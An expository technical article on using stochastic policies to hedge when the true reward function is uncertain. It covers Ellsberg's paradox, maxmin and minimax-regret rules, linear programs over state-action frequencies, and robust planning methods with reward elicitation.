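# Randomized policies as hedges when the true reward is unknown

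## The choice problem: several candidate rewards and no probabilities

A randomized policy leaves some of an agent's choices to chance. It can serve as a hedge when the agent does not know which of several goals is right. If each goal calls for a different action, choosing among the actions at random gives the agent some chance of success whichever goal is right, and its worst expected result across the goals may be better than with any single action. Economists have disputed since 1961 whether randomizing in this way protects the agent from anything.

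The goals here are reward functions, which assign a number to each action in each situation, with higher numbers for better results. A hospital treatment planner may know how each drug changes a patient's condition and still not know how much extra life outweighs a month of pain. Each answer gives a different reward function. The candidates that the planner cannot rule out make up the *reward set*, and the planner attaches no probabilities to them.

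### Rewards, policies and discounting

Choices often come in sequence, and what the agent does now changes what it can do later. The usual model of such problems is the Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by the states, the actions available to the agent, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the reward, and the probabilities of the starting states. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state's probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In the hospital, the states are patients' conditions and the actions are treatments.

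A policy tells the agent what to do in each state. A deterministic policy names one action per state, while a *stochastic policy* gives probabilities for the actions, and the agent draws from them again each time it returns to the state. Grand-Clément warns that stochastic policies can be hard to explain to the people who must carry them out, since a doctor who follows one leaves part of the decision to a random number generator.

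To compare policies, the agent needs one number for a whole stream of rewards. The common choice is the expected discounted return,

$$R_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $r$ the reward function, $s_t$ and $a_t$ the state and action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ a discount factor of at least 0 and less than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of the same reward now, and a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10.

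An agent that knows its reward function gains nothing by choosing randomly. The expected reward of a random choice between two actions is a weighted average of their expected rewards, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. Any reason to randomize must therefore come from the agent not knowing its reward function.

### Risk and ambiguity

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where numerical probabilities apply, from uncertainty that nobody can measure. The statistician Leonard Savage later proposed axioms for rational choice. Anyone whose choices obey them acts as if they had assigned a probability to every event. If all reasonable people obeyed the axioms, Knight's distinction would not affect their choices.

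In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg described a case in which many reasonable people do not act as if they had assigned probabilities to the outcomes. Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in a proportion the bettor does not know. Urn II holds exactly 50 of each. The bettor chooses an urn and a colour, and the bet pays 100 dollars if a ball drawn from that urn is that colour and nothing otherwise. People typically do not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but most would rather bet on red from Urn II than on red from Urn I, and the same is true for black.

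No probability fits these answers. Let $p$ be the probability of drawing red from Urn I. The preference about red implies that $p < 1/2$, but the preference about black implies that $1-p < 1/2$, which means that $p > 1/2$.

Ellsberg collected the answers informally, and they were not unanimous. Some people were indifferent between the urns, and a small minority preferred the unknown urn for both colours, which violates the axioms just as badly. Seeing two balls from Urn I, one red and one black, made people slightly less reluctant to bet on it but didn't change the pattern. Ellsberg gave most weight to what people chose after reflection. Some understood the axioms, saw that their choices violated them, and kept their choices, including Savage when Ellsberg last asked him.

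Ellsberg used *ambiguity* for a quality of the information behind a judgement of likelihood, which depends on how much information there is, how reliable it is, and how far its parts agree. Economists now use the term for uncertainty without a single assigned probability distribution, as with the draw from Urn I. *Risk* is uncertainty with known odds, as with Urn II. A set of candidate rewards without probabilities is a case of ambiguity.

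In Ellsberg's questions, nobody could choose both the urn and the colour. Ellsberg remarked in a footnote that people who could choose both could flip a coin to decide which colour to bet on in Urn I, and that this might affect their choices. Howard Raiffa based an objection on the same possibility that year.

### The maxmin rule

Pessimism can explain how people choose between Ellsberg's urn bets only if it applies to the unknown odds and not to the known ones. Ellsberg pointed out that the worst possible payoff of every bet is zero dollars, so someone who looked only at worst payoffs should be indifferent among the bets.

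Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, gave the rule that does this. They describe each option as an *act*, which means a list of what the option yields in each state of the world. The agent holds a set $C$ of probability distributions over the states and values an act $f$ at its lowest expected utility across the set:

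$$J(f)=\min_{P\in C}\ \sum_{s}P(s)\,u(f(s)),$$

where $u(f(s))$ is the utility of what $f$ yields in state $s$. The *maxmin rule* is to choose the act for which this minimum is highest. Suppose a bettor thinks the chance of red from Urn I could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and count a win as 1 and a loss as 0. A bet on red from Urn I is then worth 0.3, and so is a bet on black, while either bet on Urn II is worth 0.5. These are the typical preferences.

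Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the formula from axioms about preference. Under uncertainty aversion, the axiom that bears on hedging, an agent that is indifferent between acts $f$ and $g$ finds any mixture of them at least as good as either one. They form the mixture state by state, as $h(s)=\alpha f(s)+(1-\alpha)g(s)$, so in every state $h$ is a lottery between what $f$ yields and what $g$ yields.

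To carry the rule over to an unknown reward, let each candidate reward play the part of a state of the world. (The word "state" now has two uses. In a Markov decision process it means a condition the agent can be in, and in the theory of acts it means, here, which reward is the true one.) A policy is then an act that yields the return $R_r(\pi)$ if $r$ is true. When the agent has no probabilities at all, $C$ contains every possible weighting of the candidates. A weighted average is never below its smallest term, so the lowest value comes from putting all the weight on one candidate, and the rule becomes

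$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ R_r(\pi),$$

with $\mathcal{R}$ for the reward set. This is close to an older idea in statistics. Gilboa and Schmeidler connect their rule with the minimax criterion of Abraham Wald, who thought it generally reasonable when a prior distribution does not exist or the experimenter does not know it.

### Three actions and a coin

The smallest interesting case has two candidate rewards, $r_1$ and $r_2$, three actions, and a single decision, so that discounting plays no part.

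| Option | Value under $r_1$ | Value under $r_2$ | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Fair coin between A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Actions A and B have the same form as the bets on red and on black from Ellsberg's Urn I. Action C is worth the same whichever reward is true, like a bet on an urn with exactly 40 winning balls in 100.

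An agent that follows the maxmin rule and must choose a single action takes C. If the agent instead had a definite probability $p$ for $r_1$, A would be worth $p$ and B would be worth $1-p$. The larger of these is at least 0.5, so one of them is always better than C. Only an agent that assigns no probabilities to the candidates, or is very unsure of them, would therefore choose C. If the agent knew that each candidate had a probability of at least 0.4, A and B would each be worth at least 0.4 in the worst case, and C would no longer be ahead.

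Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin and takes A on heads and B on tails. Whether $r_1$ or $r_2$ is true, one of these actions is worth 1 and the other 0, so the expected value is 0.5. This raises the worst case from 0.4 to 0.5, and no other way of choosing among the three actions does better. *Minimax regret*, which chooses the option whose largest shortfall from the best achievable value is smallest, gives the same ranking here. The best achievable value is 1 under either reward, so the largest shortfall is 1 for A and for B, 0.6 for C, and 0.5 for the coin.

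These figures assume that the two rewards have already been put on a common scale. Grand-Clément notes that adding a constant to a single reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves the optimal policies unchanged. With two candidate rewards, doing this to only one of them can change the maxmin choice. If we add 5 to every value under $r_2$, A's lower value becomes 1, the best of the three, so a maxmin agent chooses A without randomizing. If we instead multiply $r_2$ by ten, the best coin picks A ten times in eleven.

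A dislike of gambling is no reason to doubt that the coin's 0.5 is worth more to the agent than C's 0.4. The reward numbers work as utilities, which already include the agent's attitude to known odds, so an even chance of 1 and 0 is worth exactly 0.5 to it. But a coin toss between A and B may not give the agent an even chance of 1 and 0. Once the coin has landed, the agent takes either A on heads, with a worst case of 0, or B on tails, with a worst case that is no better.

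### A coin before the state and a coin after it

*Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Saito, 2011) illustrates the difficulty with two tree diagrams of bets on red and black. The bets have the same payoffs as A and B.

In one tree, the coin is tossed first, and heads and tails each have probability one half. After heads, the agent holds A, which yields 1 if $r_1$ is true and 0 if $r_2$ is. After tails, the agent holds B, which yields 0 if $r_1$ is true and 1 if $r_2$ is. In both cases, the tree forks on which reward is true, with no probabilities assigned to the branches. Modelling the coin as resolved before the state is called *ex ante randomization*.

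In the other tree, the fork between $r_1$ and $r_2$ comes first and the coin toss comes last. If $r_1$ is true, heads leads to 1 and tails to 0, and if $r_2$ is true, these payoffs are reversed. On either branch the agent faces a lottery with known odds. This is *ex post randomization*, in which the coin is modelled as resolved after the state. In *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, Akita and Nakamura (2025) formalize ex ante randomization as a lottery over acts, and ex post randomization as a single act whose result in each state is a lottery.

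Every combination of coin and reward ends in the same payoff in both trees. For an agent with a probability $p$ for $r_1$, the order makes no difference, because averages of averages come out the same either way: $\tfrac12 p+\tfrac12(1-p)$ and $p\cdot\tfrac12+(1-p)\cdot\tfrac12$ are both one half. A minimum and an average do not change places so easily. If the agent averages over the coin within each state and then takes the minimum, it gets

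$$\min\left(\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot 0,\ \ \tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12\cdot 1\right)=0.5.$$

If it takes the minimum on each side of the coin and then averages, it gets

$$\tfrac12\min(1,0)+\tfrac12\min(0,1)=0.$$

By the upper calculation the coin beats C, and by the lower one it loses to C by a wide margin.

The upper calculation applies to the ex post tree. The ex ante tree can be valued in two ways. An agent that evaluates the whole plan before the toss gets an expected value of 0.5 under either reward, while an agent that values each branch by what it will hold there gets 0. Saito therefore says that ex ante randomization hedges expected payoffs before the toss but not the payoffs after it. In the later paper *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, Saito (2014) calls both valuations legitimate and says the choice between them depends on whether the agent believes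 the coin removes the uncertainty.

Much of the theory of ambiguity uses a framework that ignores whether the coin is tossed before or after the uncertain state is resolved. Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann (1963) modelled the state as a horse race and the coin as a roulette wheel, and assumed that the agent does not mind which comes first. Monet and Vergopoulos, in *Ambiguity, randomization and the timing of resolution of uncertainty* (2024), observe that putting the race first is harmless when the agent has subjective probabilities, but excludes plausible patterns of choice when the agent is averse to ambiguity. Gilboa and Schmeidler worked in this framework and formed mixtures state by state, so their randomization is ex post. Their rule gives 0.5 to an act that yields an even lottery under each reward, but it does not determine whether that act is available to an agent with a coin and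 only A, B and C to choose from.

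## Why the best worst case usually calls for a stochastic policy

Suppose the agent evaluates a policy as a whole, before tossing any coin, by its expected return under each candidate reward. We used this valuation earlier to calculate a worst case of 0.5 for the coin toss between A and B. If we accept it, the argument for randomizing is geometric, and it applies to an agent that makes a long series of decisions as well as to one that chooses once.

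### Describing a policy by what it does, and how often

The geometry is hard to see in a policy's action probabilities, because the return is not a simple function of them. Grand-Clément gives an example in which an agent starts at a fork, where action 1 leads to a left-hand room and action 2 to a right-hand room. In the left-hand room, action 1 leads to a good final state and action 2 to a bad one. In the right-hand room, the outcomes are swapped. The agent ends well if it always takes action 1 or always takes action 2. But if it averages these two policies by tossing a fair coin in every state, it ends badly half the time.

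The remedy is to describe a policy by its *state-action frequencies*, the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state:

$$\mu^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr{}^{\pi}(s_t=s,\ a_t=a).$$

The agent collects every reward by taking some action in some state, so its return is

$$R_r(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\mu^{\pi}(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

For a fixed reward function this is linear in the frequencies, and for fixed frequencies it is linear in the reward function.

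Only some tables of nonnegative numbers can be frequencies, since an agent can act in a state only as often as it gets there. For every state $s'$,

$$\sum_{a}\mu(s',a)=p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\mu(s,a),$$

where $p_0(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$ and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ the probability of moving there from $s$ after action $a$. Any nonnegative table that satisfies these equations belongs to some policy, namely the one that takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\mu(s,a)/\sum_b\mu(s,b)$. At the fork, this recipe repairs the average. Neither of the two original policies ever takes action 2 in the left-hand room or action 1 in the right-hand room, so the averaged table has zeros there. The policy recovered from it tosses a coin at the fork and then takes the correct action in whichever room it reaches.

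The recipe also shows that memory does not help an agent that does not observe its rewards as it collects them. Even if a policy uses the whole history of states and actions, its frequencies satisfy the same equations. Some policy that uses only the current state therefore has the same frequencies, and so the same return under every candidate reward.

The equations and the requirement that no frequency be negative define a polytope, the many-dimensional counterpart of a polygon. Its corners are the frequencies of deterministic policies, and every other point is a weighted average of corners. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses this picture to explain why optimizing a slightly wrong reward often raises the true reward at first and then lowers it. An agent can achieve the frequencies at a point between the corners by choosing one deterministic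 policy at random at the start and following it throughout, or by following the matching stochastic policy, which chooses an action at random in each state. Both methods give the same expected return under each candidate reward.

### Where the worst case peaks

An agent with one known reward maximizes a linear function over the polytope. A linear function always reaches its maximum at a corner (perhaps at other points too), so a deterministic policy is good enough. An agent with $K$ candidates $r_1,\dots,r_K$ that follows the maxmin rule maximizes something else:

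$$W(\mu)=\min_{1\le i\le K}\ \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r_i(s,a).$$

This function is concave, meaning that its value at an average of two points is at least the average of its values at those points. We can see this by looking at the candidate that is worst for a mixture of two policies. The mixture's return under that candidate is an average of the two policies' returns under it, and each of those returns is at least that policy's own worst case.

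A concave function can peak anywhere in the polytope. If a policy chooses A with probability $x$ and B otherwise, its worst case is the smaller of $x$ and $1-x$, which rises from 0 at one corner to 0.5 in the middle and falls back to 0 at the other.

The peak can also move with the agent's starting point, which never has to happen when the reward is known. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, there are two states, the agent acts once, and an unknown number $t$ between 0 and 1 fixes the rewards. In the first state, the sensible action yields $1-t$. In the second, the agent can take a certain 0 or a risky action that yields $2t-1$. If the agent knows it will start in the second state, it takes the certain 0, since $2t-1$ could be as low as $-1$. But suppose it is equally likely to start in either state. A high $t$ then lowers its reward in the first state but raises the risky action's reward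 in the second. The best plan is to take the risky action with probability 1/2 if it starts in the second state. This gives an expected reward of 0.25 for every $t$, while always taking the certain 0 there could give an expected reward as low as 0.

### A linear program, and how much randomness it needs

With $K$ candidates, Grand-Clément writes the agent's problem as

$$\max_{t,\ \mu}\ t\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad t\le\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r_i(s,a)\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,K,$$

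with $\mu$ restricted to the polytope. The variable $t$ can rise only as far as the lowest of the $K$ returns, so its maximum is the best worst case. This is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, and standard software solves large ones quickly.

The program also limits how much the agent has to randomize. Adding a slack variable for the difference between $t$ and the return under $r_i$ turns each inequality into an equation, which gives one equation per state and one per candidate. Some optimal solution lies at a corner of the program's feasible region, where no more variables are nonzero than there are equations. (The region now includes $t$ and the reward constraints, so its corners can be stochastic policies.) States that the policy never visits drop out of the count, because every term in their equations is zero. If the policy visits $n$ states, at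 most $n+K$ variables are therefore nonzero. One of them is $t$, which we can make positive by adding the same constant to all the candidates. That leaves at most $n+K-1$ nonzero frequencies, and each visited state needs at least one, so some optimal policy uses at most $K-1$ actions beyond one per visited state. With two candidates, the agent needs to randomize in at most one state, between two actions, however large the problem is.

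The same number appears in work on constrained decision problems, where the agent maximizes its return under one reward while keeping its returns under $M$ others at or above fixed levels. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) proves that some optimal policy needs at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one, even with countably infinitely many states. To apply this result to the worst case, let $t^*$ be the best achievable worst-case return, and maximize the return under $r_1$ while keeping the return under each of the other $K-1$ candidates at least $t^*$, so that $M = K-1$. Any solution earns at least $t^*$ under every candidate, so it is a maxmin policy.

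A policy that randomizes in only one state may still have to do so every time the agent returns there. The 1996 paper gives an alternative policy that randomizes only for an initial stretch and is deterministic afterward. For long-run average rewards, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* similarly shows that, under a condition on how the states connect, the agent never needs to randomize in more than $M$ states. An agent may also prefer to randomize only once, at the start. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery*, prove for undiscounted total costs that a mixture of at most $M+1$ deterministic policies is enough. By the same substitution, one draw among at most $K$ deterministic policies is enough.

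In the example with A, B and C there is one state, and the program is small enough to solve by hand. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the probabilities of the three actions. The constraints are $t\le a+0.4c$, $t\le b+0.4c$ and $a+b+c=1$. Adding the two inequalities gives

$$2t\le a+b+0.8c=1-0.2c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad t\le 0.5-0.1c.$$

Any probability on C lowers the maximum value of $t$, so $c=0$. Then $t$ can reach 0.5 only if $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5. Choosing A and B with equal probability is therefore the unique optimum, and it uses one more action than a deterministic policy, as the bound allows. An agent that faces the same choice at every step and never sees its rewards gets a discounted return of $0.5/(1-\gamma)$, or 5 when $\gamma=0.9$.

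### The least favourable prior

A Bayesian agent, one that assigns probabilities to the candidates, never gains by randomizing. Even so, there is always some weighting of the candidates under which the maxmin policy is as good as any other. Let $w=(w_1,\dots,w_K)$ be nonnegative weights that sum to 1, and write $R_i(\pi)$ for the return under $r_i$. The *least favourable prior* is the weighting under which the best achievable expected return is lowest. That lowest value equals the best worst case:

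$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{w}\ \sum_i w_iR_i(\pi)\;=\;\min_{w}\ \max_{\pi}\ \sum_i w_iR_i(\pi).$$

On the left, the inner minimum is reached by putting all the weight on the candidate that is worst for $\pi$, so the left side is the best worst case, $v$. On the right, the agent knows the weighting before it chooses its policy, so it can do no worse, and the right side is at least $v$.

The other half of the proof uses the polytope. Each policy corresponds to a point $(R_1(\pi),\dots,R_K(\pi))$, and because returns are linear in the frequencies, these points form a polytope too. It contains no point from the region where every coordinate exceeds $v$, since that policy's worst case would then be better than $v$, the best possible. Both sets are convex, which means that each contains the line segment between any two of its points, and some flat surface separates any two convex sets that do not meet.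 The equation of that surface gives weights $w_i$, not all zero, for which the weighted sum of coordinates is never higher at an achievable point than at a point in the region above $v$. No weight can be negative, because the coordinates in that region grow without limit and a negative weight would make the sum arbitrarily low. We can therefore rescale the weights to sum to 1. Points in the region come arbitrarily close to $(v,\dots,v)$, where the weighted sum is $v$, so no policy has an expected return above $v$ under these weights. The right side is therefore at most $v$.

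The equality depends on both the policy set and the reward set being convex. An agent that can't randomize has only the corners of its polytope, and its best worst case in the example is C's 0.4. If the right side allows only $r_1$ and $r_2$, without their weighted averages, an agent that knew which reward it faced would earn 1, not 0.5. Adding all the weighted averages to the reward set closes this second gap without changing any policy's worst case. Grand-Clément proves the equality for every reward set that is convex, closed and bounded.

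A maxmin policy $\pi^*$ earns at least $v$ under every candidate, so it earns at least $v$ on average under a least favourable prior $w^*$. No policy earns more than $v$ on average under $w^*$, so $\pi^*$ is a best response to $w^*$. This is a simple case of the link between good decision rules and priors that Wald established in statistics. In the example, the better of A and B is worth least when both rewards have probability one half. Its value is then 0.5, which is also what the coin earns.

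Under the prior, A alone and B alone are each as good as the coin, so software that relies on the prior may choose a single action instead. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) works through nearly the same case, with one state and three actions worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) under two rewards. Solving for the least favourable weights gives one half each, along with the correct best worst case, $3/(2(1-\gamma))$. But an agent that then maximizes the weighted reward may always choose the first action, which has a worst case of 0.

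The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains the trap with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays the three moves equally often, every strategy breaks even on average. A player should still mix the moves equally, because the opponent could exploit anything else. This reason does not apply to an unknown reward, which does not change in response to the agent's policy. The reason to prefer the coin to A alone is the maxmin rule itself, and an agent that really believed in even odds would not need that rule.

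### When a deterministic policy is enough

If C's value rises from 0.4 to 0.6 under both rewards, adding the two inequalities gives $t\le 0.5+0.1c$, so the agent should take C for certain. If C's value is exactly 0.5, C and the coin are equally good.

By the minimax equality, a deterministic policy achieves the best worst case exactly when some weighting of the candidate rewards makes it a best response and puts weight only on candidates under which it does worst. C passes this test because, with even weights, it scores 0.6 while A and B score 0.5, and it does equally badly under both rewards. A fails because it does worst only under $r_2$, and the best response with all the weight on $r_2$ is B.

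Randomizing also gains nothing when each action's reward can be bad independently of the others. Researchers call such a reward set *sa-rectangular*, after the states and actions: every state-action pair has its own set of possible rewards, and any combination of values from these sets is a candidate. The worst candidate then gives every pair its lowest reward, whatever the policy, so that

$$\min_{r}\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)=\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,\min_{r}r(s,a).$$

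The right side is the return under a single pessimistic reward function. This return is linear in the frequencies, so some corner is optimal. Grand-Clément shows that a deterministic policy is still enough if the transition probabilities are also unknown, provided they too vary independently for each state and action.

Suppose that A and B each yield either 1 or 0, and that the agent cannot infer one value from the other. The reward set now includes a candidate under which both yield 0, so the coin's worst case drops to 0 and C, with its certain 0.4, is the best choice. The coin was a good hedge only because, under $r_1$ and $r_2$, one action succeeded whenever the other failed.

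A hospital planner can face either kind of doubt. If the planner does not know how much a month of pain should count against extra life, a harsh treatment looks better when pain counts for less and a gentle one when it counts for more, so randomizing between them may raise the worst case. If instead the planner does not know how much patients mind the separate side effects of two drugs, randomizing does not protect against the worst case, because patients may hate both.

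Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024), in *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty*, object that treating uncertainties as fully independent is often too pessimistic, since the worst rarely happens everywhere at once. They study a model that Mannor, Mebel and Xu named "Lightning Does Not Strike Twice", in which only a limited number of rewards can fall below their normal values. Under this limit, randomizing can again improve the worst case. In Wu et al.'s smallest example, choosing between two actions with equal probability guarantees an expected reward of ½, while the best deterministic policy guarantees 0.

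### The cost of ruling out coins

A designer may still insist on a deterministic policy. Wu and colleagues point out that a hospital that randomizes between treatments may face questions of liability, and that a self-driving car that behaves differently in identical situations is hard for pedestrians to predict and authorities to certify. Sometimes an action represents something that can't be changed every day, such as the layout of a factory. Pseudorandom numbers make a policy's choices reproducible, as the 2020 blog post notes, but the designer still has to account for those choices.

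The designer gives up some of the worst case and also takes on a much harder computation. The problem of finding the best deterministic policy can be NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for all cases would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. Two known candidate rewards are enough to make it so. The proof in the blog post starts from a map of $N$ cities joined by one-way roads and asks whether some round trip visits every city exactly once, a classic NP-hard question. Let the cities be states and the roads actions, and pay the agent 1 each time it leaves its home city. A round trip through all $N$ cities pays

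$$1+\gamma^N+\gamma^{2N}+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma^N},$$

and a deterministic policy can earn exactly this amount only by making such a trip. The post asks for a policy that meets two thresholds, one from above and one from below. To get a worst-case problem, let the return under $r_1$ be the amount by which the agent's earnings exceed the target, and let the return under $r_2$ be the amount by which they fall short. The worse of the two is 0 if the earnings are exactly on target and negative otherwise. So the best deterministic worst case is 0 if the round trip exists and below 0 if it does not, and anyone who could compute it would have answered the question about the map. With coins allowed, the same problem is an easy linear program.

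Wu and colleagues show that finding the deterministic policy with the best worst case is NP-hard even when the agent makes only two decisions and only one final reward can deviate from its normal value. For that case they give an efficient algorithm that guarantees almost a fifth of the best deterministic worst case. For longer problems with more deviations, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction unless every problem in NP can be solved efficiently. Mannor and colleagues had already found an efficient method for finding the best stochastic policy, however many rewards can deviate. NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, though, and in a small problem a designer can compare the deterministic policies one by one.

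### The units of reward

The argument for randomizing is weakest where it compares returns under different candidate reward functions. Taking a minimum over $r_1$ and $r_2$ makes sense only if a unit of return under $r_1$ is worth as much as a unit under $r_2$. We can't determine this from either reward function alone, and the maxmin choice depends on it.

If we multiply $r_2$ by 3, B is worth 3 under $r_2$, and a policy that takes A with probability $x$ and B otherwise has a worst case of $\min(x,\,3(1-x))$. The two terms are equal at $x=0.75$, so the optimal probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The agent chooses B less often even though B is worth more, because a small chance of 3 is enough to keep the expected return under $r_2$ up, and the remaining probability can go to A, which raises the return under $r_1$. For any positive multiplier $k$, the optimal probability of A is $k/(k+1)$,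 which depends on the units of reward but is always strictly between 0 and 1, so the agent always randomizes.

Adding a large enough constant to every value under one reward can stop the agent from randomizing. If we add 10 to every value under $r_2$, the least favourable prior puts all its weight on $r_1$ and the agent chooses A with certainty, even though the differences between actions are unchanged under both rewards. Adding 1 is already enough, and adding a smaller positive constant makes the agent more likely to choose A.

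Minimax regret removes this dependence on constants. In symbols, the agent minimizes its largest shortfall,

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{i}\ \Big[\max_{\pi'}R_i(\pi')-R_i(\pi)\Big].$$

The agent can still use a linear program after finding the best return under each candidate. A constant added to $r_2$ cancels because it raises both terms in the bracket equally, but a factor multiplying $r_2$ does not cancel. If $r_2$ is tripled, a policy that takes A with probability $x$ falls short by $1-x$ under $r_1$ and by $3x$ under $r_2$, and these are equal at $x=0.25$.

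| Change to $r_2$ | Probability of A, maxmin rule | Probability of A, minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Multiply by 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Add 10 | 1 | 0.5 |

The two rules respond to the tripling in opposite directions. A maxmin agent shifts towards A, because reward is now harder to earn under $r_1$ than under $r_2$. An agent that minimizes regret shifts towards B, because it now loses more by choosing A when $r_2$ is true. With the original numbers both agents toss a fair coin, but they agree only because that example is symmetric.

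Minimax regret also has a drawback, since an option that the agent never takes can change its choice. Add to the original example an action D, worth $-10$ under $r_1$ and 2 under $r_2$. The best achievable value under $r_2$ is now 2, so the fair coin's largest shortfall rises to 1.5. B alone falls short by 1 under either reward, and no mixture does better. The minimax-regret agent therefore switches from the coin to B, even though it would never choose D. A maxmin agent would keep the coin.

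Another approach is to put all the candidates on a common scale before comparing them. Karwowski and colleagues do this for an agent that has one approximate reward and knows only how far it may be from the true one. They treat reward functions as vectors, where an angle of zero between two rewards means that they rank all policies alike. Their reward set contains every reward within a given angle of the approximate one, all scaled to the same length. The maxmin policy then maximizes the return under the approximate reward, minus a penalty that grows as the policy's frequencies point away from that reward. The penalty is also heavier when the given angle is wider. Karwowski and colleagues say that fixing the length loses no generality, since rescaling a reward does not change how it ranks policies. This holds for each reward by itself, but the maxmin policy depends on the rewards' relative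 lengths, as the tripled $r_2$ shows.

The same paper also rescales rewards so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. In the example, this would undo both the tripling and the added 10 and bring back the fair coin, even if the tripling were correct because three times as much was at stake under $r_2$. A hospital planner who rescales this way treats the gap between the best and worst treatments as equally important under every candidate reward, even if that gap is a few days of discomfort under one and years of life under another.

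## Planning and learning methods that hedge by randomizing

Since at least 2007, researchers have built planning and learning methods that use stochastic policies to hedge against an unknown reward. These methods rate a whole policy by its expected return before any of its random choices are made. Published tests are mostly encouraging but rarely separate the benefit of randomizing from the benefit of planning for many rewards at once.

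### Planning with a partly known reward

People find it hard to put exact numbers on their preferences, so the planner in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) needs only an upper and a lower bound on the reward for each action in each state. It looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

Minimizing the maximum regret over a short list of candidate rewards is a linear program. But bounds on 50 separate rewards define a box with $2^{50}$ corners, and the largest regret could occur at any of them. The planner therefore starts with a few rewards and finds the best policy against them. It then searches the whole box for the reward under which this policy has the most regret, adds that reward to the list, and repeats. It stops when the search finds no reward that gives the policy more regret than those already on the list. The search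 is slow because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair. A faster approximation kept the average error in minimax regret well under 10%.

When each reward has its own separate bounds, randomizing doesn't help a maxmin agent, but it can still reduce worst-case regret. Suppose that A and B can each be worth anything from 0 to 1. An agent that always takes A loses 1 if A is worth 0 and B is worth 1, while an agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin loses at most 0.5 on average.

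The planner also asks the user yes-or-no questions, such as whether a particular reward is at least 5, and each answer halves the range for that reward. It tends to ask about rewards that have wide ranges and matter to the current policy, or to the rival policy that causes its largest regret. Regan and Boutilier tested it on 20 random problems with 10 states and 5 actions. On average, it found a nearly optimal policy in fewer than 50 questions and brought the maximum regret to zero in fewer than 100. By the end, it had found an optimal policy even though the ranges still had 67.8% of their original total length. Always asking about the widest range cut the total length to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly.

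In another test, which had 900 state-action pairs, the planner allocated computing resources to two servers. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered 12% of the pairs. A maxmin planner that chose its questions in the same way covered 68% of the pairs.

Once the maximum regret is zero, the planner's policy is optimal under every remaining candidate reward, and so is each deterministic policy in the mixture. The planner can therefore use any one of them and no longer needs to randomize. In this setting, randomizing is a temporary measure for an agent that has to act before it has asked enough questions to bring the maximum regret to zero.

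Later work sped up the computation by using policies that are optimal for at least one candidate reward. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) calls these policies *nondominated*. Huan Xu and Shie Mannor had shown in 2009 that an agent can minimize its maximum regret by randomizing over only nondominated policies, but they also proved that computing the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard.

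The number of nondominated policies depends mostly on how many unknown numbers determine the reward. In random problems with 64 states, Regan and Boutilier found about 10 such policies when there were four unknown numbers and about 6,100 when there were eight. The average running time rose from about 5 seconds to 22 hours. But a partial list is often enough. With 256 states and six unknown numbers, 500 policies gave the minimax regret to within 2%.

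Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, sped up the search for nondominated policies by dividing the reward set into regions with flat boundaries. Each nondominated policy is optimal in one region. The algorithm crosses each boundary of a region to find the policy on the other side, and continues until it has visited every region. Its running time is proportional to the number of nondominated policies, while each step of the earlier algorithm gets slower as the list of policies grows. On problems with 64 states and about 10,700 nondominated policies, an approximate version reached an error below 1% in 32.5 seconds, while the earlier algorithm did not reach that level in 20 minutes.

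A planner can also revise its list of policies as the user answers questions. Regan and Boutilier (2011), in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, tried this on a model of a system that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands. The unknown reward weighs finishing the task against delays and intrusive prompts. The planner found the optimal policy after about 60 questions by dropping policies that the answers had ruled out and adding new ones. With a fixed list, its bound on regret stopped falling at about 18% of the initial level.

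These experiments compare decision rules, algorithms or ways of choosing questions, but none compares the stochastic policy with the best deterministic one. They therefore do not show how much randomizing reduced regret.

### Apprenticeship learning as a game

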